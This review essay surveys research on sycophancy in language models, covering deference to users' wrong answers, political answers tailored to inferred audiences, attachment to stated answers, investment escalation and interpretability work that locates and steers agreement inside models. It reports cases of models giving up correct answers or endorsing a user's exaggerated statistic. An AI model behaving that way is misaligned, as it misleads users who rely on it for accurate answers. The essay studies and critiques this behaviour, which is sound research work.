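Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, tried to separate Deutsch and Gerard's two kinds of influence by measuring how certain models were. They asked seven models the same multiple-choice questions 50 or 100 times each and treated a model as certain of an answer if it gave that answer every time. They then asked the model to choose between its original answer and a new, wrong option.

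Most models switched answers more often when they were uncertain. On economics questions, GPT-5.4 switched 5.5% of the time when certain and 21.9% when uncertain. On medical diagnosis, the difference was small (16.6% against 18.1%). Guo and colleagues call switching under certainty "pure sycophancy" and compare it to normative influence, while switching that grows with uncertainty resembles informational influence.

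The second comparison is more convincing than the first. A model that gives the same answer 50 times may still be wrong, so it could have good reason to consider another option. The standard prompt also only asked the model to "consider" the new option, without claiming that the user believed it. Switching after such a prompt is weak evidence of sycophancy.

A more direct test is to change who will see the answer. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) ran this test on GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. The user stated a wrong answer in a sentence such as "I believe the answer is C". Some prompts told the model that the user would see its reply and could respond, while others told it that only an independent grader would see it. Both kinds of prompt stated that only factual correctness counted.

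The user's claim moved the models towards the wrong answer by about the same amount in both conditions. The researchers checked that the models understood who would see the reply and could use this information in a separate task where it affected their score. The comparison is the model equivalent of asking people for their opinions in private, and the result suggests that the models were not adjusting their answers for the person who would read them.

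But the result doesn't rule out approval as the original cause, since a model that learned to agree from human ratings could keep agreeing when there is nobody to please. The instruction that only correctness counted may also have reduced any attempt to please the user in the first condition.

Other results in the same study support the information explanation. The models followed a wrong answer far more often when the prompt attributed it to a textbook, an expert or another credible source than when it presented the answer as the user's belief. When a professor and the user backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually sided with the professor. Still, the models followed an unsupported claim from the user more often than one from a friend or stranger. This could be because they favour the user or because they reasonably give less weight to hearsay.

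### How do models compare with Bayes' rule?

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad also told models that a source had been right 20%, 50% or 90% of the time. The models followed the source more often when its stated accuracy was higher, as they should. On a question with ten options, a model might be 80% sure of A and consider the other nine equally likely. If a source that is right 20% of the time names B, the model should keep A. If the source is right 90% of the time, the model should become about 65% sure of B and switch, even if B turns out to be wrong.

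The size of the change also matters. In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) tried to measure it. They asked models to estimate, for example, how likely a negotiation was to succeed, or whether people would consider an action moral. They also asked how likely a new piece of evidence would be if the prediction were true and if it were false. From these estimates they calculated what each model should have believed after seeing the evidence. Some prompts added that a named third party expected a particular outcome, and others said that the user did.

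The user's opinion raised Claude Haiku 4.5's estimate by about as much as a move from 50% to 54%. A third party's opinion produced roughly half that increase. For GPT-4o mini, the increase from the user's opinion was comparable to a move from 50% to 60%, and a third party's opinion produced about four-fifths of it. Llama 3.2 3B moved slightly away from a third party's opinion but a long way towards the user's.

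These models were not good at applying Bayes' rule even before the user gave an opinion. Claude Haiku 4.5's estimates were off by about 27 percentage points both before and after. The user's opinion usually increased the error when a model had overreacted to the evidence, and tended to reduce it when the model had underreacted.

Atwell and colleagues' correct answer takes the new evidence into account but, unlike the one in the worked example, gives the user's opinion no weight, so it can't distinguish a small, justified movement towards a well-informed user from a small, unjustified one. The models are also mostly small or old, and the tasks involve moral and cultural judgments as well as predictions, so the results are only a rough guide to how current models handle plain facts.

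### Does it matter if the user claims to be an expert?

If the user in the two-option example is right 90% of the time, the model's confidence in its own answer should fall from 80% to about 31%, and it should accept hers. But anyone can claim to be an expert. If half of the users who claim this are right 90% of the time and the other half 60%, the model's confidence should fall only to 57%, and it should keep its own answer.

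Models respond to the expertise of someone the prompt cites, much as people shift further towards experts than towards peers. *Who Endorsed It?* (2026) found that models followed a wrong answer more often when its endorser was described as more expert. A small DeepSeek reasoning model even became more confident in wrong medical answers when a board-certified physician endorsed them. Guo and colleagues also found that models switched more often when an expert suggested the new option, but their expert was an attending physician or a panel of senior economists, not the user.

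There is less evidence about users who claim to be experts. In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar and Chopra (2026) gave eight models trivia questions with one of two cues for the same wrong answer. One cue began "According to the verified source", and the other included "I'm a domain expert and I'm pretty sure". The first made seven of the eight models abandon 45% to 88% of their correct answers. The claim of expertise had less influence on most of them. OLMo-2 responded about equally to both cues, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not give more wrong answers with either cue.

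The user's sentence claimed both expertise and confidence, so the comparison doesn't show what the claim of expertise added. Kumar and Chopra cite Wang and colleagues, who found that stated expertise alone had little effect and that first-person wording had more effect than third-person wording. Models may therefore be right to discount a user's credentials but wrong to give so much weight to the word "verified", since users can claim either without proof.

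### Do current models still do it?

Current frontier models still side with users who are wrong, but to very different degrees. In one of Shapira, Cheng and Orgad's comparisons, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 78%. Half of the suggestions correctly replaced a wrong first answer from the model, so these figures are not error rates.

The low figure for Opus 5 also has a drawback, because the model adopted suggestions from a reliable source only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5. Instructions telling models not to defer to the user also made them less likely to accept corrections from reliable sources. The models could reply only with a letter, so neither could write that it was now less sure.

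*Pander Score* (Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, 2026) measured such partial shifts in ordinary written answers. The researchers tested 18 models on 349 claims, such as whether daily social media use makes teenagers more anxious. Other language models judged how strongly each user message and each reply supported the claim. The researchers chose claims on which users were unlikely to know anything the model didn't, and removed messages that contained new evidence, so the justified shift should be small.

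A score of 0 means the model's expressed belief doesn't follow the user's, and 100 means it moves as far as the user's, in log-odds. If a model sounds 50% sure when the user seems neutral, a score of 28 means it would sound about 65% sure to a user who seems 90% sure and 35% sure to one who seems 10% sure. With a score of 7, those figures would be 54% and 46%.

| Model, August 2026 | Score in conversation | Score when given a task |
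|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 28 | 70 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 16 | 65 |
| Grok 4.6 | 14 | 34 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 | 18 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 5 | 17 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 | 19 |

The ranking is more reliable than the exact scores. Two language models wrote the user messages, and every tested model scored 8 to 22 points higher in conversation on one writer's messages than on the other's. Claude Fable 5's score of 1 may therefore combine some agreement with users on one set and some contrariness on the other.

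All 18 models sided with users more when users gave them a task based on a claim than when users asked about the claim itself. Botas and colleagues counted only tasks where the truth clearly mattered, so a request for debating points would not qualify, but a doctor's request for a report justifying a patient's discharge might. In one case, the user asked for signs with an exaggerated health statistic. Grok 4.6 repeated and endorsed the number, while Claude Fable 5 wrote the signs with a corrected one.

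## What do models do when they do not know the user's views?

Tetlock's second prediction was that people who must answer to a stranger think more carefully. A model that knows nothing about its user might do the same, but it could also do one of four simpler things, and each would look different in the data:

- It could give its default lean, the answer that its training made most likely. Its answers would then fall mostly on one side of the scale, and a neutral description of the user would leave them there.
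- It could hedge, in which case individual answers, and not just their average, would be near the midpoint.
- It could decline, and would then refuse more often when the user's views are hidden than when they are visible.
- It could reason at greater length. Its text would contain more words, whether or not it considered more perspectives.

More careful thought should raise the score for integrative complexity even when the answers are about equally long.

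### A default lean, or a guess about who is asking?

In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 500 multiple-choice survey questions on which American Democrats and Republicans disagree most. They checked which party's supporters each model's answer was closer to.

| What the prompt reveals about the person asking | Answers closer to Democrats (range across models) |
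|---|---|
| Nothing | 70–77% |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% |

Without a cue, all six models had a clear default lean. Telling the models that the person asking was an academic studying language models, which was a neutral cue, changed each model's figure by at most five points. The models had little room to hedge because they had to reply with a single letter.

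Törnberg and Schimmel suspect that these models were assuming an audience even when the prompt didn't describe one. For the 30 most divisive questions, they asked the models which answer the person asking wanted to hear. With no cue, the models named the Democratic answer 75% of the time, compared with 87% when the person asking was a progressive and 19% when the person was a conservative. When asked to describe the person, they nearly always named a researcher, pollster or academic. If models assume that a bare question comes from a liberal academic, removing the user's politics from a prompt doesn't recreate Tetlock's condition, in which the audience's views are unknown.

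But a simpler explanation for the 75% is that a model given no information about the user might just name its own answer. These models' own answers were closer to Democrats' about 75% of the time.

A smaller test also suggests that the models' guess about who is asking matters less than their own lean. The researchers described the person asking as an ordinary American, a retiree filling in a survey, or a student doing homework. If the models leaned left mainly to suit a liberal academic, the first two descriptions should have moved their answers well to the right, but the shift was only about 7% as large as the one the conservative cue produced. The student description had almost no effect. Törnberg and Schimmel themselves accept that the lean is real.

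Many models decline political questions when they can answer in their own words, but not knowing the user's views doesn't seem to be the main reason. Refusal rates depend heavily on the system and topic. In Macmillan-Scott and colleagues' test, Claude Haiku refused users described as politically neutral less often than it refused liberals or conservatives.

Fu and colleagues' results support the second prediction most strongly. Their models left out one side's facts or arguments least often when they had no cue about the user. However, every prompt contained a balanced news item, so a model could write a balanced reply by repeating it. When a prompt also gave the user's opinion, it added an argument for one side only. The results are therefore evidence that knowing about the user makes replies more one-sided, but weaker evidence that not knowing makes a model think harder.

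### Hiding the user from the model

Researchers can also start with a prompt that shows which person is the user, then hide that information. For *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) wrote 60 disputes, such as one between roommates about when to wash the dishes. Each prompt contained both people's full accounts. The researchers varied only which account they labelled as the user's and which came first. The model had to reply "You" or "Them".

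Both models tested favoured whichever side belonged to the user. Making a party the user raised the log-odds of siding with that party by 9.3 for GPT-4.1 (d = 1.18) and 16.1 for the small model Qwen2.5-7B (d = 3.42). Each d is the average change divided by how much the change varied between disputes, so these values aren't comparable with the effects on students. The answer "You" always meant siding with the user, so a model that tended to produce that word would look sycophantic. This tendency can't explain all of GPT-4.1's answers, because it sometimes leaned against the user.

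Asking the models to disregard the user worked poorly. GPT-4.1 still shifted reliably towards the user (by between 2.5 and 6.6) when the researchers told it to ignore which party was the user, or to answer as if it didn't know. Telling it not to be sycophantic made it favour the other party by 5.9. Qwen's shift stayed above 11 under every instruction.

Christian and Mazor then rewrote the disputes in the third person, replacing "my side" and "their side" with labels such as "Person D" and "Person Q". A model that reads only this version can't favour the user, because the text doesn't identify which person is the user. They gave each original model a verdict on the rewritten dispute, presented as coming from a copy of itself, and let it make the final decision. GPT-4.1 followed the verdict 79% of the time, and the remaining shift towards the user was much smaller than with instructions alone.

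GPT-4.1 accepted 83% of the verdicts that favoured the user and 76% of those that didn't. Christian and Mazor call this knowing sycophancy, since the model had been given an unbiased answer. But the same gap would appear if the model weighed the verdict as evidence alongside its own biased reading of the dispute. Qwen reportedly followed 94% of verdicts that favoured the user and 89% of the rest, but only 85% overall, which is inconsistent because an average can't be lower than both of its parts.

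The same study shows that asking a model to pretend it doesn't know something is a poor substitute for withholding the information. In another test, the models made decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan. When GPT-4.1 was told the person's race or gender, its answers differed from those it gave without that information by 3.9 on average, again in log-odds. When the researchers asked what it would have decided if it hadn't known the person's race or gender, the difference grew to 9.2. An experiment on unknown audiences therefore has to remove the information about the user.

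Removing cues to a user's views is harder than deleting a sentence such as "I vote conservative". The term "illegal immigrants" in a question is also a political cue, and Macmillan-Scott and colleagues found that such terms shift models' answers. Models are also unreliable at removing cues themselves. When GPT-4.1 rewrote the decisions for a copy of itself, it failed to remove gendered pronouns in 18% to 33% of cases, depending on the instruction.

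Blinding can also remove useful information. A user's answer to a factual question may be evidence of the correct answer, especially if she knows the subject. But hiding which roommate is the user removes nothing useful when the question is who should wash the dishes, because the user's identity has no bearing on it.

Blinding a model to the user's views shows how much of its answer depended on the user, but not whether the model thinks more carefully when blinded. One-word verdicts about dirty dishes can't settle that second question because they contain no reasoning to score.

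### Telling a model that it must justify itself

No published study appears to have run Tetlock's full comparison on language models. It would require prompts that mention no audience, prompts that tell the model it must justify its answer to someone whose views are not given, and prompts that do the same but give the person's views. Research on "AI accountability" is mostly about something else. *Follow the Norm* (2026), for example, cites Lerner and Tetlock's work as background on the concept, but is about who should answer for an AI system's design, use and outcomes.

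An experiment on debating comes fairly close to testing this. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) first asked four models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3, for their views on moral dilemmas and other questions of opinion. They kept the 145 questions on which the models' answers stayed the same when the questions were reworded. They then told each model that it would have to convince a judge and asked which side it wanted to defend. Some prompts described a judge likely to disagree with the model's original view, while others gave no information about the judge's opinions.

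All four models rarely switched sides when they knew nothing about the judge, and switched much more often when they knew that the judge disagreed (p < .0001). Similarly, in the 1989 experiment, students expecting a stranger stated nearly the same opinions as students expecting nobody.

However, the prompt told the models that their goal was to win. Choosing the side that the judge already favours is a sensible way to do that, and doesn't show that a model would state a different opinion if someone asked for one. The models also wrote arguments only when the prompt described the judge. Otherwise they only chose a side, so the study can't compare how carefully they argued before known and unknown judges.

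Shapira, Cheng and Orgad's test is the other close comparison. Models followed the user's mistake about as often when only a private grader would see their answers as when the user would. The grader is much like the audience that Lerner and Tetlock recommend, since it cares about accuracy and has expressed no opinion. But the models expected to be scored in both conditions, so the experiment can't show how being judged affects their answers, and nobody asked them to give reasons for those answers.

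There also seem to be no published integrative complexity scores for models' answers with and without a cue about the user. Scoring thousands of answers by hand would be slow, but programs can do some of the scoring. *The Language of Dialogue Is Complex* (2019) describes a program that scored texts considerably better than earlier ones.

That program relies on features of syntax, and its creators acknowledge experts' warning that simple rules for counting content can't measure complexity. This could be a particular problem with chatbots. If a model routinely writes "on the other hand", a program might score an answer as weighing two considerations when it only lists them. Trained scorers who don't know which prompt produced each answer should therefore check at least a sample of the scores.

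### Does longer reasoning reduce agreement?

Many models can write out intermediate steps before they answer. If this worked like preemptive self-criticism, it should make them less likely to adopt a user's mistake.

Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, tested this by asking six models the same questions twice, once for a direct answer and once for step-by-step reasoning followed by an answer. The user suggested a wrong answer with a sentence such as "I think the answer might be B". The table shows how often each model adopted the wrong answer, separated by whether the model had been right without the suggestion.

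| Model | Originally right, direct answer | Originally right, with reasoning | Originally wrong, direct answer | Originally wrong, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8% | 17% | 25% | 45% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 22% | 14% | 43% | 25% |
| GPT-3.5 | 32% | 24% | 61% | 27% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51% | 25% | 73% | 35% |
| o3-mini | 5% | 1% | 13% | 7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 38% | 8% | 54% | 20% |

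Reasoning reduced agreement in five of the six models, often by half or more, but roughly doubled it in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Most of these models date from 2024 or earlier. o3-mini, from early 2025, reasons internally even when told to answer directly, so its result is harder to interpret.

The evidence on newer models is less encouraging. Liu and colleagues tested three Chinese models and found that reasoning made switches from correct to wrong answers more common in some and less common in others. On political questions, Törnberg and Schimmel found the largest swings towards a conservative user in GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, the two they describe as reasoning models. Six models are too few to show that reasoning caused the larger swings, but it evidently didn't prevent them.

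Having a model reason at all is also different from having it reason for longer. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) compares the length of models' reasoning with how often they agreed with the user on questions about images. The correlation was weak, positive in some cases and negative in others. Extra reasoning might still help, because models may write more on harder questions, where they are also easier to sway, and this could hide a benefit. A better test would repeat the same question with different limits on reasoning length.

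Longer text can also be worse. Feng and colleagues found that some models reached the user's answer through calculation errors or one-sided arguments. The user's suggestion barely changed the length, vocabulary or sentence structure of the reasoning, so a word count would not distinguish reasoning that tested the suggestion from reasoning that only justified it.

What a model reasons about probably matters more. Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, had six models consider what they would answer if the prompt had suggested the opposite. This nearly eliminated the effect of the suggestion, and the models still responded to real evidence. Telling them not to be sycophantic helped less and sometimes backfired.

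When models consider the opposite suggestion, they do something close to what Tetlock thought people do before meeting a stranger, whose objections could come from either side. But the researchers told the models to do this, and hiding a user's views might not have the same effect. The researchers' measure also rewards consistency, so a model could score well by giving the same wrong answer whatever the user suggests.

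## Do models defend a position they have already stated?

Tetlock's third prediction was that people who have taken a side put most of their thought into justifying it. Before testing this on a model, researchers have to decide what it means for a model to have taken a side.

A student who has told her partner that she supports the death penalty remembers saying so and knows that her partner remembers it too. A language model instead produces each reply from the text of the conversation so far, including its own earlier answers. If someone deletes an answer from that text, the model has no record of having given it, unless the product stores information from past conversations and adds it to the text. Researchers can therefore test a model in ways they can't test a person, such as by hiding its earlier answer from it or telling it that someone else wrote the answer.

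### Showing a model its own answer

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked models which of two latitudes belonged to a city. A second prompt either showed the model its answer or replaced it with "xx". The same prompt described an adviser, another language model, whose answer was the same, the opposite or hidden, and gave the adviser's accuracy, which ranged from 50% to 100%. The adviser was fictional, so the researchers could choose its answer and accuracy. The model then gave a final answer.

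Most of the results come from Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, which answered 2,000 questions in each of 36 conditions. Without advice, Gemma never changed its answer when its first answer was visible, and changed about one answer in eight when it was hidden, judging from the averages. Those changes are ordinary variation between runs. The table shows how often four models changed their answers after opposing advice.

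| Model | Own answer hidden | Own answer visible |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 85.0% | 39.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.8% | 39.2% |
| GPT-4o | 87.9% | 83.8% |
| o1-preview | 81.8% | 36.2% |

Showing the models their own answer made three of them much less likely to change it. It had little effect on GPT-4o, which changed its answer most of the time after opposing advice, whether or not its answer was shown.

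Gemma was not just copying what it had written. In an easier task, where it had to say which of two numbers was even, it changed its own answer 8.8% of the time. When the researchers replaced that answer with the wrong one, Gemma changed it 74.5% of the time.

It also mattered who had written the answer. When the prompt credited the visible answer to another language model, Gemma changed it 33.2% of the time, compared with 31.3% when the answer was hidden. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that Gemma irrationally sticks only to its own answers. But the prompt said that the other model's accuracy was unknown, which gave Gemma a reason to ignore that model's answer. A fairer test would describe both models as equally accurate.

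Even so, I think "irrational" is the right word for the main result. Showing Gemma its own answer raised its confidence in that answer by about 21 percentage points, although the answer contained no new information about the city.

### Overreacting to disagreement

Kumaran and colleagues estimated a model's confidence from the probabilities it gave to two options, then compared how much advice changed that confidence with the change implied by Bayes' rule. When Gemma's answer was hidden, opposing advice moved its confidence 2.58 times as far as Bayes' rule implied, while supporting advice moved it only about 1.1 times as far.

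If an adviser is right 60% of the time and disagrees with a model, the model should switch only if it was less than 60% sure of its answer. With such an adviser, Gemma switched more than half the time unless it had been at least 92% sure. When the adviser was right 50% of the time, which makes its advice worthless on a question with two options, Gemma still usually switched if it had been less than 77% sure.

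The advice came from another model, not the user, so this isn't quite sycophancy. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that training on human ratings may have made models too deferential in general, but they did not test this. Yao and colleagues' work gives the idea some support, since they found that models drop answers after an objection mainly once they have had later training.

### Why one model can do both

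A model can be both too attached to its answer and too easily talked out of it, because different things trigger the two tendencies. Seeing its answer raised Gemma's confidence in that answer by 21 points on average, and opposing advice lowered it by 48. Suppose Gemma starts out 75% sure. If we simply add these averages, opposing advice lowers its confidence to 27% when its answer is hidden, so it switches. When its answer is visible, its confidence ends up at 48%, and it is about as likely to keep its answer as to switch.

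For an adviser who is right 75% of the time, Bayes' rule gives 50%, so the two errors nearly cancel out in this example. Something similar happened with Gemma in the experiment. After opposing advice, its confidence was on average 30 points too low when its answer was hidden, but only 9 points too high when its answer was visible. GPT-4o's confidence was still 25 points too low when its answer was visible.

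Whether GPT-4o kept its initial answer depended mostly on whether anyone disagreed. With that answer visible, the model changed its answer 0.7% of the time when it got no advice and 83.8% of the time when the advice opposed that answer. Asking "Are you sure?" falls somewhere between giving no advice and giving opposing advice.

This makes it hard to get a second opinion within one conversation. A neutral request to answer again will probably produce the same answer, and an objection may well produce a different one, whether or not the first was right. Asking again in a new conversation, without mentioning the first answer, avoids both problems. The models in this experiment are from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

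### When the user keeps disagreeing

Kumaran and colleagues' models faced one round of advice and could reply only with a letter. Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues*, wrote 500 test conversations in which models reply freely over five rounds. In the debate conversations, they assign the model a side, and the user repeats a general disagreement each round. They record when the model first abandons its side and how often it changes sides. According to Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion*, Hong's study found that larger models gave way less and that training models to be assistants made them give way more.

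The user in these debates never gives a reason, so a model that keeps its position is behaving well. But *FIGS* (2026), a later test of sycophancy, points out that a model that ignores even good reasons would get the same score. A model may also give up a side it was assigned more easily than one it chose.

Nogueira and colleagues tested 13 models on 38 topics in Brazilian Portuguese, with Claude Opus 4.6 playing the user for five rounds. The user either asked for the model's opinion and pressed for an answer, or argued for one side without ever asking for an opinion. The researchers counted a model as sycophantic on a topic if it ended up agreeing both with a user who supported a claim and with a user who opposed it.

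The paper says that arguing produces two to three times as much sycophancy as direct questioning, and Timoneda repeats this claim. The paper's results show a smaller difference. The median model was sycophantic on 50.0% of topics when the user asked and 78.9% when the user argued, about 1.6 times as many. The rate at least doubled for only two of the 13 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick. The direct questioning also lasts five rounds, and users with a view state it at the start and argue for it while they ask.

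The researchers also scored a sample of conversations after every round. When the user asked for an opinion, the share of replies on the user's side rose from 22% in the first round to 71% in the fifth. When the user argued, the share rose from 41% to 78%. The most common change was from a neutral reply to one that took a side; reversing a position was less common.

Nogueira and colleagues picked cases in which a model had taken a side when talking to an undecided user, then had a new user argue for the opposite side. Claude Opus 4.6, playing the new user, persuaded the model in 71.0% of cases. The much weaker Sabiazinho-4 did so in 58.6%. When the model had been neutral with the undecided user, Opus persuaded it in 83.6% of cases and Sabiazinho-4 in 77.3%.

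Having a view therefore seemed to make the models slightly harder to persuade, though better arguments helped to overcome this resistance. But the experiment measures how well a model's default lean holds up against an argument, not how committed it is to a position it has stated. The model had taken its side in a different conversation, and nothing in the new one showed that it had done so. A test of commitment would need the same user to get the model's opinion first and then argue against it.

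Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking gave way in only 6% to 27% of cases, whoever argued with them. Haiku sometimes went too far and took whichever side the user opposed, which makes its answer depend on the user just as much as agreeing would.

Models also give way to each other. In *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (2025), groups of models debated questions with known answers. They were usually least sycophantic in the first round and became less likely to defend correct answers as the debate went on. Models whose task is to win a debate may hold their positions more firmly, or at least be more confident. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) had ten models hold 60 policy debates and privately rate their chances of winning after each of three rounds. Both sides tended to rate themselves likely to win, so at least one was overconfident.

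### Do models put more money into a failing decision?

In *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025) gave Staw's investment task to OpenAI's o4-mini. In some trials, the model chose which of two divisions should get $10 million, and in others a predecessor had chosen. After seeing the results, the model split another $20 million between the two. The table shows how much the division chosen first received on average.

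| Who made the first choice | After bad results | After good results |
|---|---|---|
| The model | $4.65 million | $14.41 million |
| A predecessor | $5.18 million | $14.19 million |

The model invested least in a failing division it had chosen itself, the condition in which Staw's students had invested most. However, it invested only about half a million dollars less than in a failing division it had inherited. Responsibility for the first choice may not explain this difference, because when the model had made that choice, the prompt also said that senior management was watching closely and that its job depended on sound judgment. The scrutiny may have made the model more cautious, which would be an effect of accountability.

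When o4-mini instead advised an executive, it never supported his plan to put more money into a failing division (0 of 500 trials). But it supported moving the money elsewhere only 12.6% of the time, and supported abandoning a successful division 85.8% of the time. That pattern makes little business sense, so I would not treat this part of the study as evidence of good judgment.

The results were very different when two copies of the model discussed the decision. When the copies had equal standing, they escalated in 99.2% of trials, compared with 46.2% when one decided and the other only advised. This could be bolstering, or the copies could have reinforced each other's choices because they tend to agree.

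The model also gave most of the money to the failing division, 69% on average, when the prompt told it to play an executive who had championed that division for over twenty years. The executive was going through a divorce, had a child's college fees to pay, and owned stock options tied to the division. We can't tell which of these pressures mattered, and the options gave him a financial reason to keep investing. The model had also made no earlier decision of its own, and it may have been predicting what such an executive would do.

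*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), a more recent test, found no comparable effect in OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B. It looked for a sunk-cost effect, a greater willingness to continue because of money already spent. The effect was exactly zero in nine of twelve conditions and at most 1.9 percentage points in the others, with 160 responses in each. Giving the model a more or less agreeable personality made no difference. The model apparently almost never chose to continue, so a harder decision might still reveal an effect.

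### How this compares with people

Models resemble people most closely when nobody objects. Gemma kept its answer more often when it could see that answer, much as Deutsch and Gerard's students held on more firmly to answers they had written down. Unlike Gemma, the students could remember an answer they had erased. Kumaran and colleagues also cite research in which people first judged which way a field of dots was moving and then estimated the exact direction. Their estimates leaned towards their first judgment even though they had no audience.

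Disagreement seems to affect models differently than it affects people. People who have publicly taken a side often prepare to defend it when they expect a challenge, as the accountable students in the 1989 experiment apparently did. Many models instead give up their answer when challenged. In the investment experiments, o4-mini acting alone put less money into its own failures than into inherited ones, the opposite of the effect reported in people. Several attempts to replicate the human effect have failed, though, which weakens the contrast.

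Most of these experiments also record only whether a model keeps its answer, while Tetlock's prediction of defensive bolstering is about the reasons people give for theirs. A model could keep its answer and still discuss the other side fairly, or change its answer and give only reasons that favor the new one.

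## When a model agrees with its user, what changes inside it?

Two models can give the same agreeable answer for different reasons, and recording only their answers won't show which reason applies. Psychologists had this problem with people who changed their stated opinions before a discussion. They checked whether the change lasted after the discussion was called off, whether it also appeared in private, whether it depended on thought, and whether it affected later judgments. Not all of these tests make sense for a model.

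### Which human tests work on models?

For a model, the closest equivalent to cancelling the discussion is removing the user cue. The model is then almost guaranteed to drop its new opinion, because a fresh conversation contains no trace of the user's politics. It has just received different text, so the change is not the sign of insincerity that it might be in a person.

But memory features can carry the cue into a new conversation. Jain and colleagues had 38 students at American colleges use a chatbot for two weeks, then generated personal advice with and without a memory profile of each student. The profiles increased agreement by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 Mini. GPT-5.1 and Llama 4 Scout showed no significant change. Some of the increase may come from having any earlier conversation, since Gemini also became 9% more agreeable after synthetic conversations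 unrelated to the student.

The students also rated political explanations from two of the models. The explanations reflected a student's views more closely only when the model could infer those views from the conversations, and the difference was roughly a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale. A shift can therefore outlast a conversation, but only because the model still has access to information that reveals the user's views.

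The test of privacy is easier to adapt. When Shapira, Cheng and Orgad told models who would see their answers, the models answered almost the same way for the user as for a grader alone. Researchers can adapt the test of thought by comparing direct answers with step-by-step ones, but this has given mixed results. The test of later judgments has produced little so far, because only Grok's answers about guns followed what the user had said about abortion.

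### Reading and changing a model's activity

Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model that appears in many of these studies, has 32 layers. It represents each token as a long list of numbers, and each layer adds something to that list. Components called attention heads move information from earlier tokens to later ones. After the last layer, the list for the final token determines what the model writes next. Researchers examine this activity in several ways:

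- A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on the numbers, for example to tell whether a reply gives in to the user.
- The logit lens converts a layer's numbers into the answer the model would favour if it stopped there.
- Patching copies activity from one run of the model into another, such as from a run without the user's opinion into a run with it.
- Steering adds or removes a direction in the activity.

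A common way to find a direction for agreement is to subtract averages:

direction = average activity when the model agrees − average activity when it does not

steered activity = original activity + α × direction

A positive α should make the model agree more often, and a negative α less often.

A probe can detect information in a model's activity that the model does not use. For example, *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues, 2026) examines cases in which Gemma 3 4B answered correctly and the user then asked whether it was sure. A probe at layer 15 distinguished sycophantic from non-sycophantic cases with 99.6% accuracy. Probes on another part of the network, the feed-forward layers, reached 97.3%, but steering those layers did not help the model keep its correct answers.

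Steering selected attention heads worked better. With it, Gemma abandoned 34.4% of its correct answers, down from 40.7%, and Llama 3.2 3B abandoned 25.0%, down from 51.7%. The drop in Gemma is less convincing because steering in random directions also changed the models' accuracy by a few points.

### Where the user's answer takes over

In *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025), Wang, Li and colleagues tested seven models, each with about seven billion parameters, on multiple-choice questions about academic subjects. When the user named a wrong answer, the models chose it 63.7% of the time on average, ranging from 46.6% to 95.1%. That average includes questions the models couldn't answer on their own, so in some cases the user's answer only replaced a guess.

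In Llama 3.1 8B, the logit lens showed no clear preference in the first ten layers. Between layers 16 and 19, a preference emerged for the correct answer if the prompt contained no user opinion, or for the user's answer if it did. With the opinion present, the correct answer never had a strong lead. The opinion therefore seems to have kept the usual answer from forming, which makes "override" a slightly misleading term.

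Wang and colleagues also copied activity between runs with and without the user's opinion in the prompt. Removing the opinion's effect at layer 32 reduced Llama's agreement by 36%, and the reverse swap made it choose the wrong answer 47% of the time with no opinion in the prompt. But layer 32 is the last layer, so changing it can't show where the shift began.

Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, located the start of the change more precisely. They used science questions that a model answered correctly on its own but got wrong when the user named a wrong option. In Llama 3.1 8B, the user's opinion began to influence the final token's activity around layer 12, and the answer appeared only after layer 16. The answer appeared after layer 17 in Mistral 7B and after layer 27 in Gemma 2 9B, and in both models the opinion's influence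 again began earlier.

In Llama, a few attention heads carried most of the information about the user's opinion. Replacing the activity of four of them with their activity from a run without the opinion cut agreement from 100% to 13.5%. Agreement started at 100% because the researchers had selected questions on which the model agreed. In the other two models, the information was spread across more heads.

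These heads seem to encode which option the user named rather than the answer's content. When the researchers copied the heads' activity into an unrelated question, it raised the probability of the original wrong answer only about a fifth as much as activity from the heads that retrieve answers did. On this account, Llama first identifies the option the user named, then looks it up instead of the correct one. Mostly the same heads were involved when the user described an answer without naming it, such as "the lightest and most abundant element" for hydrogen.

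When the user objected without proposing an answer ("I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"), only four of Llama's ten most influential early heads were the same as when the user proposed one. Several of the other six encoded the model's correct first answer, and Chen and colleagues think they suppress it. If so, reducing one kind of agreement may not reduce the other. But Gemma gave way to these objections on only 0.8% of the questions it could answer correctly, too few to analyse, so this finding rests on even fewer models.

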